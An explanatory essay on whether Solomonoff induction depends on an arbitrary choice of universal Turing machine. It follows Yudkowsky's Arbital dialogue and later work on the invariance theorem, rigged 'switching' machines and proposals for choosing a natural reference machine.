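# Does Solomonoff Induction Depend on an Arbitrary Choice of Machine? The Objection in Yudkowsky's Arbital Dialogue

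## How Solomonoff induction depends on a chosen machine

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue, published in 1964 by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The method considers every computer program that could be making predictions about the data, gives short programs more initial weight than long ones, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. No real computer can carry it out, but people study it as an ideal because it specifies how probable each hypothesis is before any evidence has come in, which ordinary Bayesian statistics leaves open. However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the terms of the theory, on the machine that runs it. A different machine gives different initial weights and can give different predictions.

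Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, presented both the method and this objection in a dialogue, Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, in December 2015. The speakers are Ashley, a computer scientist who has never heard of the theory, and Blaine, who is very enthusiastic about it. Arbital was a website that its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia and discontinued in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Rob Bensinger, whose job was to tidy up Yudkowsky's Arbital pages, reposted the dialogue on the forum LessWrong on 4 March 2021 as *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021).

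Early in the dialogue, Blaine uses chess to explain why anyone should care about a method that nobody can run. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of moves and countermoves. It took another 47 years for a machine to beat the world champion, but Shannon already understood the problem. Blaine thinks Solomonoff did the same for reasoning from evidence. The comparison is a little generous. As the commenter gjm pointed out under the LessWrong repost, Shannon's search is finite, and a cut-down version of it could have played passable chess on hardware of the time, whereas Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation.

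### Programs as hypotheses

The basic task is sequence prediction. Blaine offers the numbers 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, and Ashley answers 47, since each number is the sum of the two before it. In the theory, the sequences are made of zeros and ones, and the task is to find the probability that the next bit is a 1. This is not much of a restriction, because a computer can store almost anything as bits, including a webcam feed or, in principle, everything a person has ever seen and heard.

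In the version Blaine prefers, a hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. The fair-coin hypothesis is a program that always returns 1/2. Multiplying the probabilities for successive bits gives the probability of a whole sequence, so the fair-coin program gives any particular sequence of five flips a probability of 1/32.

Evidence then counts for or against a program according to Bayes's rule. Ashley works through a case in which someone draws a green ball and then a white ball from a barrel. If the barrel has an unknown proportion of green balls, with every proportion equally likely at the start, this sequence has a probability of 1/6. If the barrel began with ten balls of each colour, the probability is roughly 1/4, and if the colours strictly alternate, it is 1/2. Bayes's rule multiplies these figures by the odds on the hypotheses before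 the draw. If those odds were 3 to 2 to 1, the products are 3/6, 2/4 and 1/2, so the three hypotheses are equally likely after the two draws.

Ashley made up the ratio of 3 to 2 to 1. Solomonoff proposed basing such numbers on the lengths of the programs. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. There are 32 strings of five bits, so each five-bit program gets 1/32. If the rule for the unknown proportion took 16 bits to write, which Ashley thinks is optimistic, it would get 1/65,536.

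Ashley sees that these weights can add up to more than 1. If "0", "1" and "01" are all programs, their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which sum to 1.25. The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so if "01" is a program, "010" cannot be one. This is enough because, if each bit is chosen by a coin toss, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^−n, the program's weight. Under a prefix-free code the tosses can never begin with two different programs, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1.

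The pieces now fit into a formula. Write x for the data so far, x1 for the same data followed by a 1, and p(x) for the probability that program p gives to x. In slightly simplified notation, the Arbital dialogue defines

Sol(x) = the sum, over all programs p, of 2^(−length(p)) × p(x)

and predicts the next bit by

probability that the next bit is 1 = Sol(x1) / (Sol(x1) + Sol(x0)).

The factor 2^(−length(p)) gives shorter programs more weight, and p(x) reflects how well each program predicted x. A program that has predicted badly has a small p(x) and adds little to the sum, however short it is. The starting probabilities that come from this weighting are the Solomonoff prior. Some programs get stuck and never return a probability for the next bit, so dividing by Sol(x) would leave the two probabilities adding up to less than 1. Dividing by the sum of the values for the two continuations makes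 them add up to 1.

The whole calculation is uncomputable. Solomonoff induction eventually learns every computable pattern, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no computable predictor can do that. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which the predictor gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2.

### Where the machine enters

Blaine's formula depends on a machine through the words "program" and "length", although no symbol in it stands for the machine. The machine determines whether a string such as 01101 is a valid program and what predictions it produces, and therefore how many bits it takes to express a given hypothesis. Ashley mentions this when first stating the rule, measuring length relative to "some arbitrary but reasonable choice of compiler or Universal Turing Machine", but neither speaker returns to it for a while.

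Philosophers and mathematicians tend to mention the machine explicitly. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the prior with a subscript U for the machine. The programs in this version print bits instead of assigning probabilities to them. The prior for a string b is the sum of 2^(−length) over the programs that make U print something beginning with b, excluding any program whose opening part is enough to do so. This is roughly the probability that U prints b when its input is coin tosses. Blaine has heard that the two versions give the same answers but admits to not seeing why. The fair coin shows how they can agree. If a program copies the rest of its input to the output, and that input is coin tosses, it prints each particular sequence of n bits with probability 2^−n, just as under the fair-coin hypothesis.

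The machine U cannot be just any machine. It has to be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program any other computer can run, given a suitable translation. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a clean definition. For every machine V there must be some fixed string p such that U, on reading p followed by any input s, does exactly what V does on reading s alone:

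U(ps) = V(s).

The string p works like an interpreter. Someone who has a Python interpreter for a new computer can run every Python program on it, but must also store the interpreter.

Because U is universal, any hypothesis with a program on some machine also has one on U, namely p followed by the original code, and so has a positive weight. A universal mixture is a weighted sum that gives every hypothesis in the computable class a positive weight. Every Solomonoff prior is a universal mixture, and Young cites a 2013 proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that every universal mixture is also the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine.

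Universality does not determine how large the weights are. There are infinitely many universal machines, and someone has to pick one as the reference machine, on which program length is measured. The definition provides no basis for that choice. Because p has a fixed length, changing the machine lengthens programs by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). This limits the disagreement between machines, but the constant can be arbitrarily large.

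### Canada invades the United States

Ashley describes a website whose author used Bayesian reasoning to argue that Canada was planning to invade the United States, starting from a prior probability of about 10 per cent. Ashley asks whether Solomonoff induction could show that the author had made a mathematical error and was not merely being silly. Blaine thinks that in principle it could, because there is a definite prior probability of an invasion, "up to a choice of universal Turing machine".

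To get that probability, Blaine first turns the question into sequence prediction. The data are everything that has reached Ashley's senses since birth or before. The question becomes how probable it is, given these data, that Ashley will see a news page with the headline "CANADA INVADES USA" within the next 300 million seconds, or about nine and a half years. Each program in the sum assigns a probability to each possible stream of future sights, and the formula combines these probabilities. Nobody could compute the sum, but it has a value once someone chooses a machine.

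Ashley later returns to the qualification. There are infinitely many machines, and the right choice could give the next observation any probability. The website's author need only choose a machine on which the programs that predict an invasion are short, and Solomonoff induction would then also predict an invasion.

Neth shows the mechanism with a much smaller case, asking what comes next after a string of ten zeros. Most people would say another zero, and would expect Solomonoff induction to predict the same, because "print zeros forever" is a simpler program than "print ten zeros, then print ones forever". In Python, the first takes two lines, while the second needs a counter and an extra loop. Neth calls a machine "natural" if the all-zeros program is the shorter one on it, and "gruesome" if that program is the longer one. Suppose A is a natural machine and B a gruesome one, with invented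 program lengths.

| Program | Length on A | Weight on A | Length on B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 5 bits | 1/32 | 15 bits | 1/32,768 |
| Ten zeros, then ones | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 5 bits | 1/32 |

Both programs give the first ten zeros a probability of 1, so the data leave the prior odds between them unchanged. If we ignore all other programs, the odds on A are 1024 to 1 that the eleventh bit is a zero, and on B they are 1024 to 1 that it is a one. Both calculations apply the same formula to the same data, and neither contains a mistake.

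The word "gruesome" alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the next one would have to be green to fit the first description and blue to fit the second. "Green" is the simpler idea only in a language that has a basic word for green and has to define "grue" in terms of it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention time to define "green".

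Neth concludes that Solomonoff's formula cannot by itself distinguish normal predictions from gruesome ones. Distinguishing them requires a reason to prefer A to B, and the formula doesn't include one, although several authors have tried to say what makes a machine natural.

Ashley says only that she would expect the right machine to yield any prediction, but a short proof shows that she is right, even when the programs left out of the toy case are included. Let M be any universal machine and x any finite record of data, and define a new machine N as follows. If the input begins with 0, N runs a single built-in program that gives probability 1 to the record x and then probability 1 to a next bit of 1. If the input begins with twenty 1s, N passes the rest to M. All other inputs are invalid. N is universal because it can do anything M can do after a prefix of twenty bits. The built-in program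 is one bit long and so has a weight of 1/2, while all the other programs together have a weight of at most 2^−20. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore less than one in half a million, and a longer prefix would make it smaller still. If the built-in program instead gave the next bit a 30 per cent chance of being 1, N's prediction would be very close to 30 per cent.

This is why Sterkenburg says that, for a given sequence, the ratio between the probabilities from two Solomonoff priors "can be literally anything", and why he reports that many regard the choice of machine as a main challenge to the theory. The website's author could use the same recipe, with a lifetime of sights and sounds as x and the headline as what comes next. On an ordinary machine, a program that reproduced such a record exactly and then added an invasion would be enormous, so its weight would be negligible.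 On the new machine, the program is one bit long because the information has moved into the machine, and the formula counts only the length of the program.

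## The bounded cost of changing the machine

The usual answer to Ashley is that changing the machine can do only a limited amount of damage. It rests on the invariance theorem, which mathematicians normally state in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

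K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

To prove the bound, let p be the interpreter that lets U run V's programs, so that U(pq) = V(q) for every program q, and let c be its length in bits. If q is the shortest program that prints x on V, then pq prints x on U, so the shortest program for x on U is at most c bits longer than q. The translation constant c doesn't depend on x, so the same constant works for every string. Swapping U and V gives a bound in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

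According to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced this measure of complexity independently, and their interests were induction, information and randomness respectively. Solomonoff published first. The abstract of Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, says that the paper will discuss how far the results depend on the exact machine, but also that it contains few rigorous results. According to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Solomonoff proved essentially this theorem and described p as the "translation instructions" between the machines. Kolmogorov's version followed in 1965 and Chaitin's in 1969. Mathematicians now often leave the machine out of the notation and write of "the" Kolmogorov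 complexity of a string, which *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) justifies by the theorem.

### From program lengths to predictions

The same translation works for the Solomonoff prior. Every program of n bits on V has a counterpart of n + c bits on U that makes the same predictions, and the counterpart's weight is 2^−c times the original's. Adding up the weighted predictions of all the programs gives

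Sol_U(x) ≥ 2^−c × Sol_V(x).

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) call this property dominance and describe it as the key to proving that Solomonoff induction converges.

To see what it means for errors, we can measure them by log loss. A predictor that gave probability 1/2 to what happened loses one bit, and one that gave it 1/4 loses two. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add up, and the total loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Taking logarithms of the inequality above shows that the total log loss on U exceeds the total on V by at most c bits. This is true of every sequence, however long, and requires no assumption about where the data come from. (Strictly, it compares the sums before Blaine's formula rescales them.)

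A similar bound applies to single programs. Sterkenburg proves that the loss of any weighted mixture exceeds the loss of each of its components by at most minus the logarithm of that component's weight. A program of n bits can therefore beat Solomonoff induction by at most n bits in total. Rescaling never increases the loss, because it never lowers the probability assigned to what actually happened.

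The Arbital dialogue never names the invariance theorem, but Blaine relies on this kind of bound when comparing Solomonoff induction with a baby. Blaine treats the baby's innate wiring as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits. Each time the inductor gives the next pixel half the probability that the baby gave it, it permanently uses up one of those bits. Blaine comes closest to stating the theorem in saying that starting from a standard universal machine does not add "any more bits of lifetime error than the complexity of that programming language". The webcam feed carries about four billion bits a second, so Blaine expects the inductor to catch up within about a second. That is plausible, but the bound limits only the total loss and would allow the loss to come much later.

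Bauwens and colleagues have collected some guesses about the size of c between two ordinary machines. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the choice would hardly matter for the complexity of *War and Peace*. His student Leonid Levin hoped to reduce the figure to several tens of bits, because complexity often appears in an exponent. It does here, so a constant of 100 bits lets two priors differ by a factor of about 10^30. Bauwens and colleagues themselves suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with the few kilobytes that an interpreter for a language like Pascal occupied on an 8-bit computer.

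### Waiting for the evidence

In Blaine's example, the data are 101010… and someone jumps to the conclusion, after the first bit, that every item has a 99 per cent chance of being a 1. Ashley designs a machine that favours this view by giving the "blind" program, which always returns 0.99, a code of one bit. Blaine supposes that Laplace's rule of succession takes 200 bits on the same machine. After M ones and N zeros, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next item is a 1, which stays close to 1/2 on these data.

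Each 1 favours the blind program by a factor of about 2, or 0.99 bits. Each 0 counts against it by a factor of about 50, or 5.64 bits. On average, the blind program loses about 2.33 bits per item to its rival, so its head start of 199 bits would last about 85 items. Laplace's rule also loses about three bits while learning that ones and zeros are equally common, so it overtakes the blind program at the 88th item. Blaine rounds this to 100 items, which take less than two seconds at 60 items a second.

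Ashley sees that giving the blind program a short code is not enough, because any better rival with a moderately short code soon gains more weight than it. The machine has to give long codes to all the better rivals, so Ashley proposes an "obstinate" machine that needs billions of bits to express Laplace's rule. It must also need billions of bits to express any other machine on which the rule has a short code. Otherwise, a short translation program followed by that code would express the rule briefly on the obstinate machine too. The obstinate machine therefore has an enormous translation constant relative to every ordinary machine.

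At 2.33 bits per item, the waiting times are as follows.

| Code length of the rival | Items before it overtakes | Time at 60 items a second |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 88 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 billion bits | about 860 million | about five and a half months |
| 1 trillion bits | about 430 billion | about 227 years |
| 1 googol (10^100) bits | about 4 × 10^99 | about 2 × 10^90 years |

Blaine points out that nobody may start with the two-billion-bit machine and switch to the trillion-bit one when the evidence counts against it, because that would mean changing the prior midway. This is fair, but it doesn't affect someone who chooses the googol-bit machine at the start. Blaine's only answer to that person is that the machine is visibly absurd.

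### What a bounded total allows

Once we fix two machines, c is a single number, and it is small relative to a long enough record. But if we fix the record first, we can make the gap as large as we like by building a machine around it, like the one in the Canada example. Sterkenburg contrasts this with the case of two fixed machines, where a sequence's complexity divided by its length converges to the same value on both as the sequence grows. This convergence doesn't determine how far apart the machines are on the sequence we actually have.

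Blaine could insist that a prior has to come before the data, so nobody may build a machine around a record they have already seen. That would rule out a machine with the website author's whole sensory history built in, but a machine chosen in advance can have much the same effect.

Given an ordinary universal machine M and any number T, we can define a new machine that accepts two kinds of input. If the input is a 0 followed by a program for M, the new machine uses that program's predictions for the first T items and then predicts a 1 with certainty from then on. If the input is twenty 1s followed by a program for M, it runs the program unchanged. The new machine is universal because it can run any program for M by adding only 20 bits. For the first T items it makes the same predictions as M, because both versions of every program agree with the original. At the next item, the versions that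 switch outweigh the ordinary ones by 2^19 to 1. The new machine therefore gives a 0 a probability of less than one in half a million, even if M was almost certain of a 0. If a 0 appears, all the versions that switched are eliminated, and the new machine goes back to agreeing with M.

The theorem holds here, since the extra loss is only about 20 bits. But nearly all of that loss falls on one prediction, and nothing in the first T items indicates that it is coming. The blind program is a poor stand-in for the Canadian invasion because half the data count against it from the start, whereas a hypothesis that Canada will invade next year can agree with everything anyone has seen so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) acknowledges the general point that a finite total number of errors implies only that future errors eventually die out.

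### Where the predictions converge

A bounded difference in total loss doesn't guarantee that two predictors will ever agree. Suppose one assigns 60 per cent probability to the item that comes next, the other assigns it 40 per cent, and they swap roles at every item. Their total losses never differ by more than 0.59 bits, but their predictions never converge. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which they fail to converge.

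If the data come from a computable source, meaning a process whose probabilities a program can calculate, the predictions on both machines converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, both machines' predictions of heads will approach 70 per cent, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero. If the source is deterministic, like the binary digits of pi, only one sequence is possible, and both machines eventually predict it.

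Neth derives the agreement between machines from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It applies when every event with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under another. Then, with probability 1 according to the first prior, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to any event shrinks to zero as the data come in. Two Solomonoff priors meet this condition in both directions, because each is at least a fixed positive multiple of the other.

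This result is strong because it covers every computable source at once. But it doesn't set a date by which all machines must agree, because the switching machine above can have a T later than any given date. Neth accepts long-run convergence for the sake of argument, but likewise notes that it gives no reason, after a finite number of green emeralds, to expect the next one to be green rather than grue.

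### Adding what we already know

Rathmanner and Hutter consider the choice of machine a problem only for short sequences, and they propose lengthening them. To continue a sequence x, we should put our background knowledge y before it and predict the continuation of yx. In the extreme case, y would contain all of science. They also suggest giving y to the machine as an extra input when measuring the complexity of each hypothesis, which suits knowledge that takes the form of a partial theory.

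One calculation shows how much relevant data can help. Suppose the sequence consists of one image repeated forever, and the image has a complexity of about a million bits. Before any data arrive, the bound on the total number of errors is about a million. After the image has appeared once, a program can continue the sequence by copying it, so the bound on future errors falls to a small constant.

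This deals with the blind program, because almost any background knowledge would contradict it. It is much less effective against the switching machine. Even given the image, that machine has a shorter code for "repeat the image until item T, then print ones" than for "repeat the image forever", and adding more background knowledge has no effect until the record passes T. A longer record also cannot protect us from someone who chooses the machine afterwards, because they can build a record of any length into it. In the Canada example, Blaine has already included everything Ashley has ever seen and heard. The proposal works if someone has already excluded machines with built-in biases of this kind. Rathmanner and Hutter assume a "natural" reference machine, but admit they have no rigorous definition of one.

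### Neth's dilemma

Convergence between machines is a property of the full Solomonoff priors, which nobody can compute. Defenders of the theory usually answer the complaint about computability by pointing to approximations. For example, one can stop the search for short programs after a fixed time and use the best ones found so far. As the time limit grows, the results approach the original prior. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both this reply and the convergence reply, because the two conflict.

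Anyone who wants to act on an approximation needs definite probabilities in a finite time. Neth therefore takes an approximation to be some computable prior that obeys the ordinary rules of probability. The proof that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern applies to any such prior. It goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. If we build an infinite sequence by always choosing a bit that the prior does not favour, the prior gives that sequence a probability of zero. But the sequence is computable, and another computable prior may well give it a positive probability. In that case the two priors disagree about which events have probability zero, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that they will converge.

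Neth illustrates this with the fair-coin prior, for which Putnam's recipe produces an endless string of zeros. Another prior might give half its weight to the fair coin and half to "zeros forever". After ten zeros, this mixed prior gives another zero a probability of over 99.9 per cent, while the fair-coin prior still gives it 50 per cent and always will. Neth also cites a worse result, a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If two priors disagree in this way about what is impossible, at least one of them must give a positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

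The term "approximation to Solomonoff induction" excludes very little. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as one for some choice of universal machine and finite limits on the calculation. This includes the fair-coin prior, though one might object that it is hardly an approximation.

Neth considers two possible solutions. One is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, since these would converge. However, each approximation rules out some computable sequence, so they would all have to rule out the same ones. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to assume only computability. A computable mixture would still keep the bound on its loss relative to each of its components, but it couldn't include every computable predictor, so someone would have to decide which to leave out.

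The other possible reply is that the uncomputable prior represents our real beliefs and approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could have such a prior, but doubts that a physical agent can. Whether one can depends on what it takes for an agent to have one prior and not another, which Neth leaves open. The problem matters less to Blaine, who presented Solomonoff induction as an ideal that is not easy to approximate. But Blaine also hopes that the ideal will yield some practical advice for the author of the Canada website, who can only use something computable.

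## Attempts to say which machines are reasonable

The mathematics allows the googol-bit machine, so Blaine needs another reason to call it absurd. In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine says that a good theory of reasoning cannot stop people from making mistakes and only has to make the mistakes more obvious. If the website's author has to pick an enormously complicated machine to make a Canadian invasion look simple, everyone else can see that something has gone wrong.

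This argument has some merit, because publishing a machine reveals the assumptions that an author hides by writing only "10 per cent". In practice, though, the author could name an ordinary machine and keep the 10 per cent, because nobody can compute what that machine implies about Canada.

Blaine also worries that the reply could become an all-purpose put-down. He thinks one should explain people's error before telling them that they are shooting themselves in the foot. He would keep that reply for "enormously complicated and jury-rigged" machines, which assumes that we can recognise a complicated machine.

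### Complicated by what measure?

Ashley expects the author to deny that the machine is complicated. To support this, the author can present a meta-machine, a second universal machine on which the first has a short code. If Blaine calls the meta-machine complicated, the author can present a third machine on which the meta-machine has a short code. Ashley later replaces this series with a single machine that runs the blind program on the code 0 and runs itself on the code 10. Measured on itself, this machine has a complexity of two bits.

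Even this construction is unnecessary. Any universal machine runs its own programs without translation, so every universal machine, rigged or not, is as simple as possible when we measure its simplicity relative to itself.

Blaine answers with Flon's law, that no programming language makes it "the least bit difficult to write bad code". When Ashley brings up the googol-bit machine, Blaine concedes that logic will not give us absolutely objective prior probabilities, at least not without principles that are outside Solomonoff induction and unknown to Blaine. This concession seems to conflict with the claim, in Blaine's closing list of advice, that rationality has "no user-controlled degrees of freedom". The choice of reference machine is such a degree of freedom unless something else fixes it.

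### Few parts under our physics

Ashley still hopes for a more objective sense of "complicated", and Blaine suggests that a reasonable machine should need few wheels and gears to build under our universe's laws of physics. Natural selection, which produced the human brain, already searches among things made of relatively few parts. Physics might then supply "a prior over priors" that gives more weight to machines with fewer parts. The machine with a lifetime of sights and sounds built in would get little weight, because it needs extra parts to store them.

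Ashley asks about someone who doubts that our physics is a good guide to complexity. Blaine asks this person only to give the idea a probability of at least 2^−1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^301,030, and says that anything lower would be "exceedingly special pleading". By the usual bound on a mixture's loss, a doubter who starts with this probability will lose at most a million bits more than someone who trusted the physical standard from the beginning. If the standard predicts each bit of data almost with certainty, while the doubter's own machine does no better than guessing, the standard overcomes its low starting probability after about a million bits, which the webcam delivers in a quarter of a millisecond.

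This is a good argument against the obstinate machine, which predicts badly from the start. It doesn't work against the switching machine, which agrees with an ordinary machine until item T, so the data up to that point leave the relative weights of the two machines unchanged. A doubter who began with a weight of 2^−1,000,000 on the ordinary machine still has that weight on it when the switch is due, and so expects the switch. A machine with a long list of switching dates, which loses 20 bits each time nothing happens, could also be wrong about 50,000 times before it used up a million bits.

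Counting parts can deal with the switching machine only if the counts serve as weights. The switching machine is an ordinary machine plus a counter and a stored number, T. Storing a T of a billion takes only 30 bits, so the machine still has few parts. If each extra part halves a machine's weight, 30 extra parts reduce it to about a billionth, and the ordinary machine largely determines the forecast. However, this requires someone to give the physical standard most of the weight at the start, and Blaine has argued only for a weight of 2^−1,000,000.

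### Short translations in both directions

Another approach tries to compare the machines with one another, without appealing to physics. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts from a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for this string, so random input produces it with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then builds the string into a second universal machine, U_bad, which prints it if the input is 0 and passes everything after an initial 1 to U_nice. On U_bad, the string has a probability of more than a half.

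U_bad can run any program for U_nice after one extra bit, but U_nice needs about a million extra bits to run programs for U_bad, because those bits have to include the string. This difference suggests a test: a machine is reasonable if it and an ordinary machine can each run the other's programs after a short prefix.

The test has to start from an ordinary machine. If someone starts from U_bad, U_nice fails because the translation in one direction is a million bits long, while another machine with the same string built in passes easily. The test therefore groups machines that have short translations between them, but someone still has to choose a group by choosing a reference machine.

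Even with an agreed starting point, it is hard to say how short a translation should be. The switching machine needs 20 bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. To run the switching machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a small routine and the number T, which together would probably take a few hundred bits. Kolmogorov expected differences of that size between reasonable machines. Yet the switching machine's forecast after item T can be almost the opposite of the ordinary machine's. A limit of a few bits would prevent this, but it would also exclude most real programming languages, if Bauwens and colleagues are right that translations for these languages run to 10,000 bits or more.

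### A random walk over machines

Müller hoped to remove the starting point by using all the universal machines at once. Suppose we feed random bits to a machine one at a time. Once it has read a bit, it treats the rest of the input as some other machine would. After reading a 1, for example, U_bad behaves just like U_nice. Each bit is thus a step in a random walk from one machine to another, and Müller allows only steps that lead to universal machines. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it began. These shares would be natural weights for the machines. U_bad would get very little weight, because the walk could reach it from U_nice only by hitting on the million-bit string by chance. Averaging the machines' probabilities with these weights would give a prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

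Unfortunately, no such distribution exists. Müller proves this with an endless chain of universal machines, M1, M2, M3 and so on. The first machine reads one bit, the next reads two, and the next reads three. If all the bits a machine reads are zeros, it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, which is why every machine in the chain is universal. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of leaving is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3, so the chance of never leaving is

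1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

A walk that reaches M1 therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of staying in the chain forever, never visiting the same machine again. Since the walk can reach M1 from any universal machine, its long-run share of time at each machine is zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus.

Smaller collections of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the collection resets to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. Random input contains the string again and again, so the walk keeps returning to the fixed machine, but someone still has to choose that machine and the string.

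Müller also shows that no such collection is uniquely natural. Any computable rule that renames strings one for one can be applied to the outputs of every machine in the collection. The translations between machines keep their lengths, so the new collection also has a stationary distribution, with the same weights. For example, a rule could leave the first T bits alone and flip every later bit, which turns "zeros forever" into "zeros until item T, then ones". Every machine with a short program for "zeros forever" then has a counterpart with an equally short program for the switch. As with Goodman's green and grue, a test based only on the lengths of translations gives no reason to prefer the original machines to their counterparts.

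Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because there is always more than one way to encode things as strings. A description of a box of gas, for instance, could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. Müller's argument for this general conclusion is informal, and it is strongest against methods that treat all encodings alike. Blaine's physical standard doesn't treat them alike, so Müller's proofs don't refute it. But Blaine would have to defend the preference for physically simple machines on grounds from outside the mathematics.

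### Averaging over all machines

Someone might instead average over all universal machines, giving each some weight, and hope that the eccentric ones cancel out. Blaine's prior over priors is an average of this kind. In August 2026 Young proved that if every universal machine has a positive weight and a program can approximate the weights from below, the average of their Solomonoff priors is again a universal mixture, and therefore the Solomonoff prior of some single machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior, however rigged, is such an average.

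The proof of the converse shows how little averaging restricts us. Let R be a rigged prior and A any average over all the machines. Since R is a universal mixture, it already contains A with some positive weight. Remove a small part of that weight, δ, and scale up what is left to get a new universal mixture R′. Then

R = (1 − δ) × R′ + δ × A.

The right-hand side averages over every machine but puts almost all of the weight on R′, which is nearly the same as R. Averaging replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights.

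Data can shift the weights, because machines that predict badly lose influence. Young has in mind collections of separate sequences, such as documents, that all come from one source. If the source starts with a weight of one in a million, the average's total log loss exceeds the source's own by at most 20 bits, however many documents there are. A machine whose bias shows up in one document after another would lose influence. In the Canada example there is only one sequence, Ashley's life, and a bias that has not yet affected any prediction has not changed the weights. Young acknowledges that the method depends on its starting weights just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on its machine.

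### Agreeing on one machine

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland made a different proposal in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026). They suggest that people should agree on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out to all of them. Physics could guide the choice, and the machine should keep the constants in their theorems small. Everything that differs between people goes into an oracle, here a tape of background information that programs can consult. If someone prefers Python, the tape holds a Python interpreter, and a program needs only a short pointer to it.

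This makes disagreements about programming languages matter little, but it moves the rest of the problem to the tape. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, the agreed machine with a finite amount of information on its tape is equivalent to another universal machine with that information built in. The arrangement of the tape matters too. They give the example of Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book are as complex as its text, unless the library gives some books a special place, such as an altar for *Hamlet*. The website's author could give the invasion a special place on the tape in the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues could reply that the tape should hold the information a person actually has, and that this is not a matter of choice.

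People also cannot simply move their past experience onto the tape, so Ashley's has to stay in the data, where Blaine put it. When a predictor receives a growing run of zeros as data, the probability it gives to a 1 falls towards zero. If the zeros are instead on the tape and the predictor starts afresh, that probability never falls below a fixed positive level, because a program that ignores the tape and prints a 1 keeps its full weight.

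### A choice of bias

Sterkenburg doubts that an argument for one machine would be an argument for Solomonoff induction. The argument for Solomonoff priors is that they eventually learn every computable pattern, which is equally true of all of them. Any reason to prefer one machine must therefore be a different one, and Sterkenburg thinks such reasons "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that helps a learner in some circumstances and harms it in others, and every computable learner has one. Sterkenburg would rather ask directly which bias suits the problem. Telling people to approximate Solomonoff induction doesn't help them choose, because for any computable method one can design a universal machine on which the approximation would run only that method.

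Ashley makes a related complaint that the 2^−1,000,000 argument never used computational simplicity. The argument required only that some principle of learning from experience have a probability above 2^−1,000,000. A doubter who gave that much weight to a sensible grandmother's forecasts would get the same bound.

Blaine has no immediate answer, but then gives cases where the computational definition matters. One concerns the hazy patches that astronomers saw through telescopes. When someone first suggested that these were distant galaxies, others objected that the idea violated Occam's razor because it implied so many more stars. Under a measure based on program length, the extra stars add little complexity, since a short program can generate a huge number of them. This is a good reason to measure code instead of counting objects, but it doesn't help choose a machine, because code length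 can be measured on any universal machine, including a rigged one.

Ebtekar and colleagues give defenders their best answer. They agree that every learner needs a bias that data cannot justify, but they argue that we should compare a predictor only with methods that someone could actually have used. Suppose we are working modulo 19, so that 19 counts as 0, and we learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and the cubic rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these examples, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. Someone could easily write a program that settles on f(x) = x after the first example, but nobody could have singled out the cubic rule before seeing all three examples without already having equivalent information.

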